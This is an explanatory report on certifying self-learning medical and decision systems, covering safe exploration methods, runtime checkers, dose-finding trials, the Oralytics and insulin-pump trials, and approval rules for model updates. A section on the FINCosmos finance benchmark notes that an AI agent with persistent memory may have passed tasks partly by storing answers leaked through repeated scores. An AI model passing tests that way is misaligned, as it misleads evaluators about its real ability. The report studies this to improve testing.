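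The confidence intervals have also been a weak point in practice. Each interval is the model's estimate plus or minus β times its uncertainty. The theory gives a formula for β, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced it with a rule of thumb such as β = 2. Without the formula, the guarantee no longer holds. The correct formula requires an upper limit on a quantity that describes how large and irregular the response curve is, and engineers cannot reliably work out that limit from what they know about a machine. In the team's simulations, a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. According to a 2026 review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, the theoretical values of β are also often too cautious.

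Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety only on *L* and a limit on the measurement noise. The statistical model still chooses which safe setting to try next, but its errors can then only slow the search. They argue that engineers can often get *L* from physics or detailed simulations.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) compared this method with a version of SafeOpt on a simulated car controller, with 100 runs per experiment. Neither method violated a safety limit, and they performed about equally well. The new method did better on harder tasks when it could start new trials before earlier trials had returned results. The extra protection didn't measurably reduce performance, but there is no evidence from this comparison that it was needed, since SafeOpt had no violations either. 100 runs without a violation are also still compatible with a violation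 rate of up to 3%.

Doctors usually want a new treatment to be no worse than standard care, but they can't observe how the same patient would have done under standard care. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) uses conformal prediction to put an upper limit on that missing outcome. If the limit is a 15-point drop in blood pressure and the doctors accept a shortfall of three points, the new treatment has to lower blood pressure by at least 12. The algorithm becomes more cautious when it misses these targets too often, and it can always fall back on standard care.

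Like the adaptive methods in the previous section, this algorithm limits violations only on average over the whole run, and it becomes more cautious only after patients have been harmed. Violations stayed within the limit in the main tests, which used a simulated chemical reaction and film ratings. It is hard to know how well this would carry over to patients, whose outcomes may take months to appear.

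Patients also change during treatment. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) subtracts an allowance for this. If a patient's clotting time at a fixed dose can rise by 5 seconds between measurements, the pump's first step can go to 13 units instead of 14. When Avery and colleagues expect gradual change, they give standard care at every other step to keep their comparison data up to date. In a hospital, half the patients would get no benefit from what the system had learned.

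### Letting a fixed checker overrule the learner

Another way to limit a learner is to put a checker between it and the patient. The checker works out whether each action the learner proposes could break a written safety rule. If it could, a simple backup controller chooses the action instead. Researchers call this shielding or, especially in aviation, run-time assurance.

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 250 mg/dL and must not fall below 70. One unit of insulin usually lowers it by 40, so a learner that aims for 110 proposes 3.5 units. After exercise, a unit might lower it by 60, and the same dose would take the patient down to 40. A checker that allows for this permits at most three units. With that dose, a patient who has exercised ends up at 70, but one who responds as usual ends up at 130 instead of 110. This loss of performance grows with the difference between the worst case and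 the usual one.

The big advantage for certification is that the checker and the backup don't learn. A certifier can examine them as it would any locked model. If they work for every action the learner could propose, the learner can change every day without affecting the guarantee.

Ordinary tests of the checker cover only the actions proposed by the learner running at the time, so they cannot show that the checker works for every action. A cautious learner rarely proposes a dose near the limit, so thousands of safe days with it are weak evidence that the checker works. A later version may propose the highest permitted dose all the time, and any small error in the checker will then affect many patients. The certifier therefore needs either a mathematical proof that the checker works or tests that concentrate on doses near the limit.

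The backup also has to take over while it can still help. Nobody can remove insulin from a patient once it is given, so a checker that is triggered only when blood sugar falls acts too late.

Lukina (2023) points out in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* that a checker can miss dangers its rule leaves out, and proposes that people inspect failures and that the checker adapt to what they find. This is sensible, but it changes the one part that was supposed to stay fixed, so each change needs its own approval. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, suggests also checking for high uncertainty and for inputs unlike the training data. Valentin's main example is a fixed model that works out an aircraft's position on a runway. If a model keeps learning, what counts as unfamiliar may change too,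 unless the checker keeps its own fixed reference data.

Overruling the learner also affects what it learns. Suppose the learner proposes a dose of five units, the backup gives two, and the patient does well. If the log records only the proposal and the outcome, the learner will treat five units as safe. A correct log records the dose the patient received. Even then, the result of the blocked dose is never observed, like that of a refused loan, so the learner's data can't show that the checker is too strict.

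### Weighing harm against benefit in dose-finding trials

Early drug trials can't avoid exploration, since their purpose is to find out which dose to use. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, developed a bandit algorithm that considers harm as well as benefit. It extends Thompson sampling as follows:

1. It assigns the first participants, 24 in the simulations, to the doses and a placebo at random.
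2. For each later participant, it draws a plausible benefit and a plausible safety score for every dose, based on the data so far and the participant's characteristics.
3. It gives each dose the score *w* × benefit + (1 − *w*) × safety, where the researchers choose the weight *w* in advance.
4. It repeats the draws many times. A dose's probability is the share of draws in which it scores best, but never less than a floor such as 10%.
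5. It uses confidence sequences to stop the trial once one dose is clearly effective enough or all of them clearly aren't.

The team simulated 1,000 trials with up to 200 participants each. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which optimizes only for benefit, exposed participants to more harm than equal randomization did, because the most effective dose was also the least safe. The new algorithm exposed them to the least harm, but it gave them less effective doses than ordinary Thompson sampling did. Its trials also needed slightly more participants before stopping than trials with equal randomization, averaging 53.5 rather than 49.0 when the drug's effects were weak.

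Kanrar and colleagues also replayed a trial of a drug for alopecia areata, an autoimmune disease that causes hair loss. The trial had 654 participants, five doses and a placebo. A model filled in the outcomes for doses that participants hadn't received, so the replay's reliability depends on the model's. Ordinary Thompson sampling favoured the highest dose, while the new algorithm favoured the middle dose, the one approved for commercial use.

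That result depends heavily on the weight. The middle dose had an average benefit score of 0.31 and a safety score of −0.11, compared with 0.44 and −0.30 for the highest dose. With equal weights, the middle dose scores higher overall, at 0.10 to 0.07. If *w* is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the highest dose scores slightly higher. Kanrar and colleagues say that the weight should reflect the disease, since cancer patients may accept risks that would be unacceptable for a skin condition. But reasonable doctors could easily disagree about whether to use 0.5 or 0.6.

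A weighted score doesn't limit harm either, because a large enough benefit can make up for any amount of it. A certifier who needs a stated limit would have to add one, for instance by removing a dose from the trial once its rate of serious side effects exceeds a set level.

Choosing the floor raises the original dilemma again. In the simulations with strong effects, with a floor of 0.5%, the confidence sequence for one dose excluded the true effect at some point in 17% of trials, against a target of about 1.7%. A floor of 10% cut this to 3%. But with three doses and a placebo, a 10% floor gives each participant at least a 30% chance of getting something other than the algorithm's first choice.

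### What the guarantees take for granted

All these methods rely on information that the learner can't produce itself. The system's own records can reveal some errors in this information, but often too late:

| What someone has to supply | Where it comes from | Can the system's records reveal an error? |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting point | Experience with the current treatment | Yes, if staff record the relevant harms |
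| A limit on how fast the response changes | Physics, simulations or expert judgement | Only after a step has gone further than expected |
| A correct measure of harm | Doctors, patients and regulators | No, because the records leave out harms that nobody measures |
| An environment that doesn't react | An assumption about patients, staff or customers | Only after people have reacted |

The current policy may be a safe starting point without being a good one. If it is the ECMO rule described earlier, a new policy can pass a "no worse" test even though the same patients would die under it.

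Defining the harm measure is difficult even in the insulin example. A pump can reduce low blood sugar by giving less insulin, which leaves the patient with high blood sugar. The user can also add a limit on high blood sugar, but has to think of it first. Thomas and colleagues state in their 2019 paper that the method doesn't prevent harms the user never considered.

People's reactions to a system can invalidate a test it has already passed. If doctors begin to ignore a new policy's alarms, for example, its success rate can fall below the limit the test established. In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes.

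Defenders of these methods can reply that every safety certificate relies on assumptions, including those for locked models, and that these methods at least make theirs explicit. An engineer can then question a stated assumption, such as the claim that clotting time rises by at most 5 seconds per unit. Avery and colleagues go further and calculate how much their guarantee weakens when its assumptions are wrong. Seldonian algorithms also require a doctor only to recognize a harmful result, not to predict which policies will cause one.

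The reply is convincing for many machines, where physics sets the limits. It is weaker for patients, because a value of *L* that is right for the average patient can be wrong for someone with kidney failure, and a value that protects everyone may be so cautious that the pump hardly learns. It is weakest for lending and hospital alerts, where the response depends on people's behaviour.

A hospital can rely less on any one assumption by combining methods. For a learning insulin pump, a fixed checker could block doses that might cause immediate harm, with a margin wide enough for the most sensitive patients. Within those limits, the pump would change its policy only after a test showed no increase in either low or high blood sugar. If a bad policy passed the test, the checker would still protect patients from an overdose.

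## Testing the learning rule instead of one version

An insulin pump that learns will soon have different settings for every patient, and the settings keep changing, so a certifier can't test every version. But the learning rule, the procedure that turns data into new settings, can stay fixed. A trial can randomly assign people to either a pump that uses the rule or usual care, let the rule run, and compare the two groups' outcomes. The results include any harm the pump does while it is still learning.

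Before such a trial starts, the maker has to settle everything that shapes the learning, or the trial can't count as evidence later. This includes the starting values, the data the system uses, how often it updates, the limits on its actions and what happens when the software fails. If the maker later doubles the size of each update, that creates a new rule that the old trial doesn't cover.

### How Oralytics learned when to send a prompt

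Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it ran in a trial from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each took part for 70 days. US rules require researchers to register such trials in advance, so the team designed the algorithm to run without improvised changes.

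Twice a day, the algorithm chose whether to send each person a prompt. It used four facts: whether it was morning or evening, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received that week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. An electric toothbrush measured the quality of each brushing session in seconds. The algorithm's reward was this figure minus a penalty for prompting people who had recently received many prompts, because too many can make later ones less effective.

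Every Sunday, the algorithm refitted a single model to the data from all participants. The model estimates the benefit of a prompt as *f*(*s*)<sup>T</sup>β, where *f*(*s*) lists the four facts and a constant, and β contains their weights. As in Thompson sampling, the algorithm considers many plausible values of β. It converts each estimated benefit *x* into a probability of sending a prompt,

ρ(*x*) = *L*<sub>min</sub> + (*L*<sub>max</sub> − *L*<sub>min</sub>) / (1 + *c*e<sup>−*bx*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>,

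and averages the results. The constants *b*, *c* and *k* set the shape of the curve. If the limits *L*<sub>min</sub> and *L*<sub>max</sub> were 20% and 80%, for example, even someone who seemed certain to benefit would get no prompt a fifth of the time. These limits let researchers measure the effect of prompts afterwards, and the smooth curve makes it more likely that a repeat of the trial would end with similar probabilities.

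The team also planned for failures. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain that the server prepared a new 70-day schedule for every participant each morning, in case later schedules didn't reach the phone. The first day of the schedule used current data. For the rest of the first two weeks, the server used the latest brushing figure and assumed that the person hadn't opened the app, since the app fetched new schedules only when opened. After that, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. If the server couldn't build a schedule the usual way, it used the 50% chance for all 70 days. It stored faulty or late data but left them out of the weekly update.

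### What went wrong and what the algorithm learned

The algorithm's server went down twice, for two days each time. The outages affected 23 and 24 participants, whose phones used their saved schedules instead. Three other times, the server couldn't read its database, so it defaulted to 50% probabilities for seven participants in total. It also failed to get app data for one participant on eight days. Automatic checks caught all of these problems.

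Two more serious problems got past the automatic checks. The software that passed schedules to the phones didn't wait long enough for the server and sent some participants blank schedules. Staff found out only because a dashboard showed that very few people had any prompts planned. Because of a separate fault, the system saved seven participants' data incorrectly, so Trella and colleagues could analyse only 72 of the 79.

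The team also checked whether anyone got far too many or too few prompts and whether any probability went outside its limits. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that these checks never found a problem, either in this trial or in MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. But on the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, the algorithm's records weren't updated to match, and one person got a decision meant for another. In both trials, the known failures came from the software around the learning algorithm. Testing the algorithm alone would have missed them, so a certifier should test the whole system.

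It is harder to tell whether the learning helped. Everyone in the Oralytics trial got the algorithm, so there was no comparison group. The main planned analysis compares brushing after a prompt with brushing after no prompt. It can show whether prompts work, but not whether the algorithm chose them better than random selection would have.

Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned anything real. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times in a world where prompts made no difference in that situation, then checked whether the real algorithm's estimates looked different from the simulated ones. The algorithm had really learned that an evening prompt helps people who have brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. It had also learned that a morning prompt doesn't help people who already brush well, get prompts often and use the app. In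 a third situation it seemed to have learned that prompts help, but the simulations without any effect produced the same pattern, so this was probably chance.

The algorithm could not learn the best time of day for a prompt, because participants had given their usual brushing times at the start and the system never changed them. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that in 47.6% of the half-days when a participant both got a prompt and brushed, the brushing came first. Better learning about whether to send a prompt wouldn't have fixed this. (The paper says prompts arrived at the usual brushing time, whereas Trella and colleagues say an hour before it.)

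A randomized trial of a new version began in January 2026. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 230 planned participants and an end date of September 2027. The new version sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 50% and instead learns when to send it. It predicts when the person will next brush and schedules the prompt before then, leaving a bigger margin when the prediction is less certain. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of planned prompt times fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% of the times participants had reported themselves.

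Everyone in the new trial gets the toothbrush and the app, but only one group gets the coaching. If that group brushes better, the result will support the coaching as a whole. It won't show that learning when to send prompts helps, because no group gets prompts at fixed times. The trial also won't test the original rule, which learned whether to send a prompt.

### An insulin pump that adjusts itself

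The iLet, an insulin pump from Beta Bionics, learns separately for each user. The FDA cleared it in May 2023. A new user enters only their body weight. The pump then gets a reading from a glucose sensor every five minutes and sets the doses itself. It keeps adjusting the background insulin and learns mealtime doses from what happened after earlier meals. The user tells the pump only whether a meal is about the usual size, larger or smaller, and doesn't count carbohydrates. Users can choose between a few glucose targets but can't change the doses the pump calculates.

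The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) tested the pump in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*. For 13 weeks, 219 people used the pump and 107 continued their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the pump and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. Both groups spent about the same share of time with very low blood sugar.

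This trial tested the learning rule as a whole. Every pump started from the user's weight, so the results include the early period when it had little data about the user. As with the new Oralytics trial, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from learning, because the pump also differed from usual care in other ways. A certifier can accept that, since the purpose of certification is to find out whether the system is safe and works.

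The main worry is severe low blood sugar, in which the person needs help from someone else. There were 17.7 such episodes per 100 person-years with the pump and 10.8 with usual care, but these rates are based on only about ten episodes with the pump and three with usual care. If the episodes were independent, the true rate with the pump could be anywhere from less than half to nine times the rate with usual care.

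Automated pumps can also fail for reasons unrelated to learning. In 2024, FDA gave its most serious recall classification to a phone app for another pump, Tandem's t:slim X2. The app kept crashing and restarting, which could drain the pump's battery, and FDA had received reports of 224 injuries.

### One shared learner is one result

The most important difference between the two trials is how many separate learners they tested. In the insulin trial, each of the 219 pumps learned from its own user. In Oralytics, all the participants shared one model, so the trial tested only one run of the learning rule.

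Suppose a hospital network wants to know how well a simple learning rule works. The rule tries treatments A and B on ten patients each, then gives the more successful one to the next 9,980 patients, tossing a coin if they tie. A's true success rate is 60% and B's is 50%. The rule has a 67% chance of choosing A, so the average success rate over many hospitals using it would be about 56.7%. But any single hospital would have a rate close to either 60% or 50%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval from one hospital's 10,000 patients extends about one percentage point on either side of that hospital's rate, so it would almost never include 56.7%. Adding patients at that hospital would only narrow the interval around a rate near 60% or 50%.

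If 100 hospitals ran the rule independently, their average would be within about one point of the right answer. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* that standard statistics work again when someone can repeat the whole learning process independently. A trial of self-adjusting pumps repeats it automatically, as long as the pumps don't share data.

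The algorithm learns faster from 79 people than from one, but sharing data helped very little in Oralytics. When Trella and colleagues simulated both designs, the average brushing score per session was 69.7 seconds with a shared model and 69.4 with a separate model for each person (missed sessions count as zero). With separate models, the trial would have tested 72 learners instead of one. A certifier could reasonably ask for a separate learner per person whenever sharing data helps this little.

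A sepsis model that learns from all of a hospital's patients applies what it learns from one patient to the others, so the certifier has to treat each hospital as one result. If the learning rule runs in 20 hospitals and never produces a harmful model, the true chance that it produces one could still be as high as 14%. With 219 separate pumps and no harmful models, that upper limit falls to 1.4%.

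A learning rule is also easier to test when feedback arrives quickly. In 13 weeks, a glucose sensor takes about 26,000 readings per person, so a pump can adjust many times and researchers can see where the adjustments lead. A hospital that retrains a readmission score once a year would need five years to show what happens after five updates, and doctors may change how they respond to the score during that time. Testing a learning rule is therefore realistic for insulin pumps and brushing apps, but for shared hospital models it would take a slow trial of many hospitals.

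### Estimating how well an algorithm performs on average

The section on data that the learner chose mostly covers methods that estimate the value of a fixed action or policy, such as the success rate of treatment A. That value doesn't depend on how the data was collected. A learning algorithm's average result depends on both the treatments and the algorithm itself, including how often it gets stuck on the worse treatment.

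Praharaj and colleagues estimate this average by simulation. Cho and colleagues also reran algorithms on a computer, but to find the success rate of a single treatment. The new method works as follows:

1. It estimates from existing data how patients respond to each treatment.
2. It runs the learning algorithm from the beginning many times on simulated patients who respond in this way. (The experiments used 20,000 runs.)
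3. It averages the results of all the runs.
4. It calculates how much this average would change if each estimated response were slightly wrong, and uses this to set the width of the confidence interval.

For the last step, suppose that a one-point error in the success rate of treatment A would change the algorithm's average by 0.8 points. If the estimate for A is uncertain by three points, this adds 2.4 points of uncertainty to the final answer. In symbols, the variance of the estimate is about

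∇*f*<sup>T</sup> Σ ∇*f* / *n*,

where ∇*f* contains these sensitivities, Σ describes the uncertainty in the estimated responses and *n* is the number of cases in the data. An algorithm that switches abruptly between treatments causes no difficulty here, because its average over many random runs still changes smoothly.

The data can come from a different algorithm or from an ordinary randomized trial. Praharaj and colleagues used a study in Uganda that offered people different rewards for completing a phone survey. Completion rates were 63.4% with no reward, 76.6% with phone credit and 72.2% with a lottery. They simulated data in which 250 people got one of the three offers at random, then estimated how well Thompson sampling would have done with the same number of people. Their confidence intervals contained the true value as often as intended. The intervals from every older method they tried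 contained it much less often.

The results were similar in the other simulations, with each setting repeated 1,000 times. The new method's 90% intervals were reliable throughout, while the older methods' intervals often weren't. The new intervals were usually wider when the data came from a learning algorithm, but the extra width is acceptable given their reliability.

A certifier could use this method to check an algorithm before anyone deploys it, or to compare two algorithms on the same data. But the data have to include enough cases of every treatment. In the hospital example, a hospital that settles on A has data on only ten patients given B, which is too few to simulate other hospitals reliably. The proof for data from a learning algorithm therefore requires something like the minimum probabilities described earlier. With three treatments and yes-or-no outcomes, the intervals from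 this proof are about 50% wider than the simple ones. The simple intervals also did well in the simulations, but they have no guarantee.

The method doesn't yet cover algorithms that use facts about each person, so it couldn't evaluate Oralytics. It also assumes that each outcome depends only on the current action. This is false for Oralytics, where yesterday's prompts affect how people respond today, and for insulin, which keeps working for hours. Praharaj and colleagues think simulation could be extended to such cases, but the simulator would need a correct model of how people change over time, which is much harder to get than three success rates.

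### Regret and rare large losses

An average can obscure how bad the worst runs are. In the hospital example, a hospital that settles on A loses about one recovery compared with using A from the start, while one that settles on B loses about 1,000. The average regret over all hospitals is about 330 recoveries, which is far from the loss at either kind of hospital.

Chakraborty proposes judging learning clinical systems by regret and by rare large losses, in addition to how well calibrated they stay over time. Regret after *T* decisions is

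*R*(*T*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> [ℓ(*a*<sub>t</sub>) − ℓ(*a*<sub>t</sub>\*)],

where ℓ is the harm from an action, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the action the system took and *a*<sub>t</sub>\* is the one that would have been best in hindsight. For rare large losses, Chakraborty borrows a measure from finance, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss among the worst 5% of cases. In the 12-month simulation from the first section, this figure rose from 0.08 to 0.28 while the AUROC barely moved. It had passed the safety limit by month 6.

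Both measures suit learning systems better than a single accuracy figure. Regret includes the losses from exploration, and it keeps growing if a system settles on the wrong treatment. A certifier can calculate the worst-5% figure across whole runs as well as across individual patients. In the hospital example, it would be about 1,000 lost recoveries, which would alert the certifier to a risk that the average doesn't show.

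However, regret is hard to measure in a real hospital because it depends on the results of actions that nobody took. Low regret also doesn't mean low harm. If every available dose is too high, a system that always picks the least harmful one has zero regret.

The worst-5% figure needs a lot of data. Among 1,000 patients, it depends on only 50, and a disaster that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not have happened to any of them. Chakraborty says these measures should complement randomized trials rather than replace them. That seems right, since a hospital can track the measures after a trial ends, when new problems may appear.

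### What a successful trial leaves open

The 219 people in the insulin trial used the pump for about 55 years in total. By the rule of three, a type of harm that never occurred in that time could occur up to 5.5 times per 100 years of use, or up to 550 times a year among 10,000 users. A larger trial would lower this limit, but only reports from everyday use can cover much rarer harms.

A trial also tests the rule only against changes that happen during the trial. Over 13 weeks, some users will get ill or change how much they exercise, but few will become pregnant or develop kidney disease. A rule that adapts may handle such changes better than a locked one, but it may also adapt too slowly or in the wrong direction. The maker can test this in simulations, but only for changes that someone has thought of beforehand.

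Equipment can change as well. If a new glucose sensor reads ten points too high, a pump that learns from it will aim for blood sugar ten points too low, even though its learning rule is the one that passed the trial. A certificate for a learning rule should therefore name the sensors and types of insulin it covers, and each new sensor should require its own evidence.

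## Approving and monitoring a stream of updates

When a whole hospital shares one model, the usual alternative to a slow trial of the learning rule is to test each new version before release. This can work well for a single update, but the errors of individual tests add up over a long series of updates.

### One update from proposal to release

Suppose a hospital uses version 3 of a sepsis model, and the maker has trained version 4 on newer records. A careful release has six steps:

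1. The maker freezes version 4, so the hospital tests exactly what it will later use.
2. The hospital collects test data from patients who arrive after that date. Both versions score every patient, but staff see only version 3's scores.
3. The hospital compares the two versions on these patients.
4. It applies a rule that it wrote beforehand. For example, version 4 may be at most one percentage point worse in sensitivity or specificity, and must be better in at least one of them.
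5. If version 4 passes, the hospital releases it and watches it closely for a set period.
6. If the results cross a limit set in advance, the hospital goes back to version 3 (a rollback).

The comparison in step 3 is biased when staff act on the scores. Suppose version 3 flags 100 patients with a 22% risk of sepsis whom version 4 would not flag. Staff treat them, and 12 develop sepsis instead of 22. The ten patients protected by treatment count as false alarms for version 3 and as correct negatives for version 4. The bias always favours the version that staff can't see, so it reverses after the release, when staff act on version 4.

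Watch periods are often too short to catch a moderate decline. If 2% of a hospital's 5,000 emergency patients a month have sepsis, one month provides 100 cases. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed.

A rollback requires the hospital to keep the old version in working order. The old version may have become unsuitable, for instance if the laboratory has since replaced its machines. The hospital then has to switch the scores off, and staff need a plan for working without them. Davis and colleagues note that commercial clinical tools have already been switched off because their accuracy declined, and that licences may forbid hospitals to retrain such tools. They call for guidance on when to pause a tool and what to tell staff meanwhile. They also point out that staff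 may notice a tool is failing before any monitoring system detects it.

### How sound tests fail in series

Suppose a maker proposes 20 worthless updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Testing each update at 0.25% instead keeps this chance below 5%, but good updates then need much more data to pass.

Allowing each version to be slightly worse than the last causes a different problem, which more data can't solve. With a margin of one percentage point, ten updates can lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If anything, a very large test makes this decline more likely, because it will reliably pass an update that is 0.9 points worse.

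Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) argues that the danger is greater for software, which is quick and easy to change. A maker may propose a slightly worse model because it is simpler or cheaper to run. Makers may also have commercial reasons for pointless changes, since competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

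They simulated several approval policies, with 50 runs for each scenario. An update passed if it was no more than five points worse in either sensitivity or specificity and was better in at least one. The table shows sensitivity in three scenarios. In the first, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse in one measure and 1.25 points better in the other, alternating between the two. In the second, the proposals first improved, then alternately got worse and better. In the third, the maker kept retraining on a growing dataset, so most updates were good.

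| Approval policy | Slow decline: final version | Ups and downs: final version | Growing dataset: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

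Comparing each update only with the current version allowed bio-creep. In the first scenario, that policy approved about nine updates, and specificity fell by about seven points. Comparing each update only with the first version did badly in the second scenario, because the first version was so poor that almost any update could beat it.

The policy in the last row avoided both problems. A candidate must not be much worse than any version approved before it, so the permitted margin applies only once rather than once per update. The policy also has an error budget, which keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 test periods below 0.2. With monthly updates, that allows about one bad approval every six years. Each test uses some of the budget, which becomes available again when the test is more than 15 periods old. Otherwise the budget would eventually run out and approvals would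 stop.

In the third scenario, the strictest policy delayed good updates, so its average sensitivity was almost ten points lower than that of approving everything. Feng and colleagues therefore designed a variant that returns budget early when a new version proves strictly better than the previous benchmark. They chose not to reward approval alone, because a maker could then collect rewards by switching back and forth between two equally good models. The variant did about as well as the strictest policy in all three scenarios.

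These error limits assume that the better of two models stays better. In another simulation, the candidates were worse on average but better at certain times. The strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating, although the average difference over the whole run was only about 2.5 points.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a policy for populations that change. The policy learns from recent results how readily to approve updates, and can also withhold predictions for a fixed penalty. The average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin, provided the population changes only by a limited amount between tests. The policy learned to withhold predictions when performance often dropped and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable. But a model that withheld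 every prediction would also stay within the limit, so a certifier would have to cap the share of patients without a score. The method also needs the true outcome of every case, and a bank doesn't have this for the loans it refuses.

### Why a test set wears out

All these calculations assume fresh test data for each update. Fresh data are expensive in medicine, so developers are tempted to test on the same patients again. They then learn something about those particular patients from each result, and the next version may work better for them without being better for anyone else.

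In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including FDA staff, simulated a developer who exploits this. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. Each of 50 changes had to pass an ordinary test, with a 10% error rate, on a test set of 100 cases. The developer changed the weight of an irrelevant variable and, whenever a change passed, moved that weight further in the same direction. At least one bad change passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

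The first part of the remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. The developer can still propose a different next update after a pass than after a failure, so over 15 tests there are 2<sup>15</sup> − 1 = 32,767 updates that the developer might propose. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them would leave about 0.0003% for each test, making the tests so strict that few good updates could pass.

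The second part is to recycle the budget by giving the share of each update that passes to later tests. This is safe because a correct approval uses up none of the permitted error, and after a wrong one, the error that the budget is meant to limit has already happened. The team also accounts for successive versions usually being similar, which makes their test errors similar too. In the most effective method, the developer writes down an updating plan in advance, and updates that stay close to it pass more easily.

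In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, dividing the budget equally averaged two approvals in 15 tests. Recycling raised the average to 4.5, and the method with a written plan raised it to 5.5. The final AUROC was 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with equal division. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the models predicted dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

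Developers dislike getting only a yes or no because they can't see what to fix. A reused test set also goes out of date. A hospital's 2022 patients may not represent its 2026 patients well, especially if the model has since changed how patients are treated.

### An agent that practised until it passed

AI agents that keep notes can also learn from repeated tests. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a finance test in which an agent must turn a vague request into a working trading strategy. A simulated investor has a detailed strategy in mind but reveals the details only when asked. The agent finds its own market data, tries the strategy on past prices and delivers the results. It passes only if the investor is satisfied and the work clears 15 essential checks, such as using no data from after a cut-off date.

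Four commercial agents and a model without tools made 150 attempts at ten tasks, and every attempt failed. One of the agents, Claude Code, was then given a memory that lasted from one attempt to the next. After each graded attempt, it read its scores and could rewrite this memory. It passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 attempts per task and a maximum of 132.

The number of attempts is weak evidence of learning, because an agent that never improved and had a 2% chance of passing each attempt would also need a median of about 34 attempts. The number of failed checks is better evidence. For the median task, it fell from 6.3 per attempt in the first five attempts to 2.6 in the last five before the pass. On three tasks, it did not fall until the agent passed.

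Practice on each task stopped once the agent passed it, so the results don't show how reliably the agent could pass it again. The main results also don't include a test of the finished memory on new tasks. Some of what the agent learned should carry over, such as delivering a log of trades with their prices. But the investor wants the same strategy at every attempt, so the memory could also have stored answers from earlier conversations.

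Cao and colleagues took several precautions against this kind of leak. For nearly all the checks that could reveal the hidden strategy, the agent sees only a score. New tasks are easy to produce because the generator can combine about 3.8 million strategies, even before it chooses their numerical settings. The team also recommends using frozen agents for public leaderboard results, since scores can leak information over repeated attempts.

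That last precaution matters most. In principle, 22 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one of 3.8 million strategies, and every attempt returns dozens of scores. A certifier should freeze the agent together with its memory and then test it on tasks it has never seen. If the agent passes ten out of ten, the certifier can conclude with 95% confidence that it passes at least 74% of such tasks.

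### What an alarm can mean

User satisfaction is a poor way to detect failures. In the FINCosmos test, the simulated investor was satisfied with 35 of the 150 attempts, but all 35 failed at least one essential check. Alarms based on outcomes are better, but they can go off for several reasons.

Suppose version 4 gives a group of patients a 22% risk of sepsis, and only 12% develop it. The alerts may be preventing sepsis, the update may be faulty, or fewer infections may be going around. A hospital can separate the first explanation from the others if it withholds the alert from a random few of these patients, as in the hold-out groups described earlier:

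| Explanation | Sepsis with the alert | Sepsis without the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right and the alert works | 12% | 22% |
| The model overestimates the risk and the alert does nothing | 12% | 12% |
| The model overestimates the risk and the alert works | 12% | 17%, for example |

If the model overestimates the risk, the hospital can run version 3 silently on the patients without the alert. If version 3 predicts their risk correctly, the update is probably at fault. If both versions overestimate it, an outside change is more likely, and a rollback won't help.

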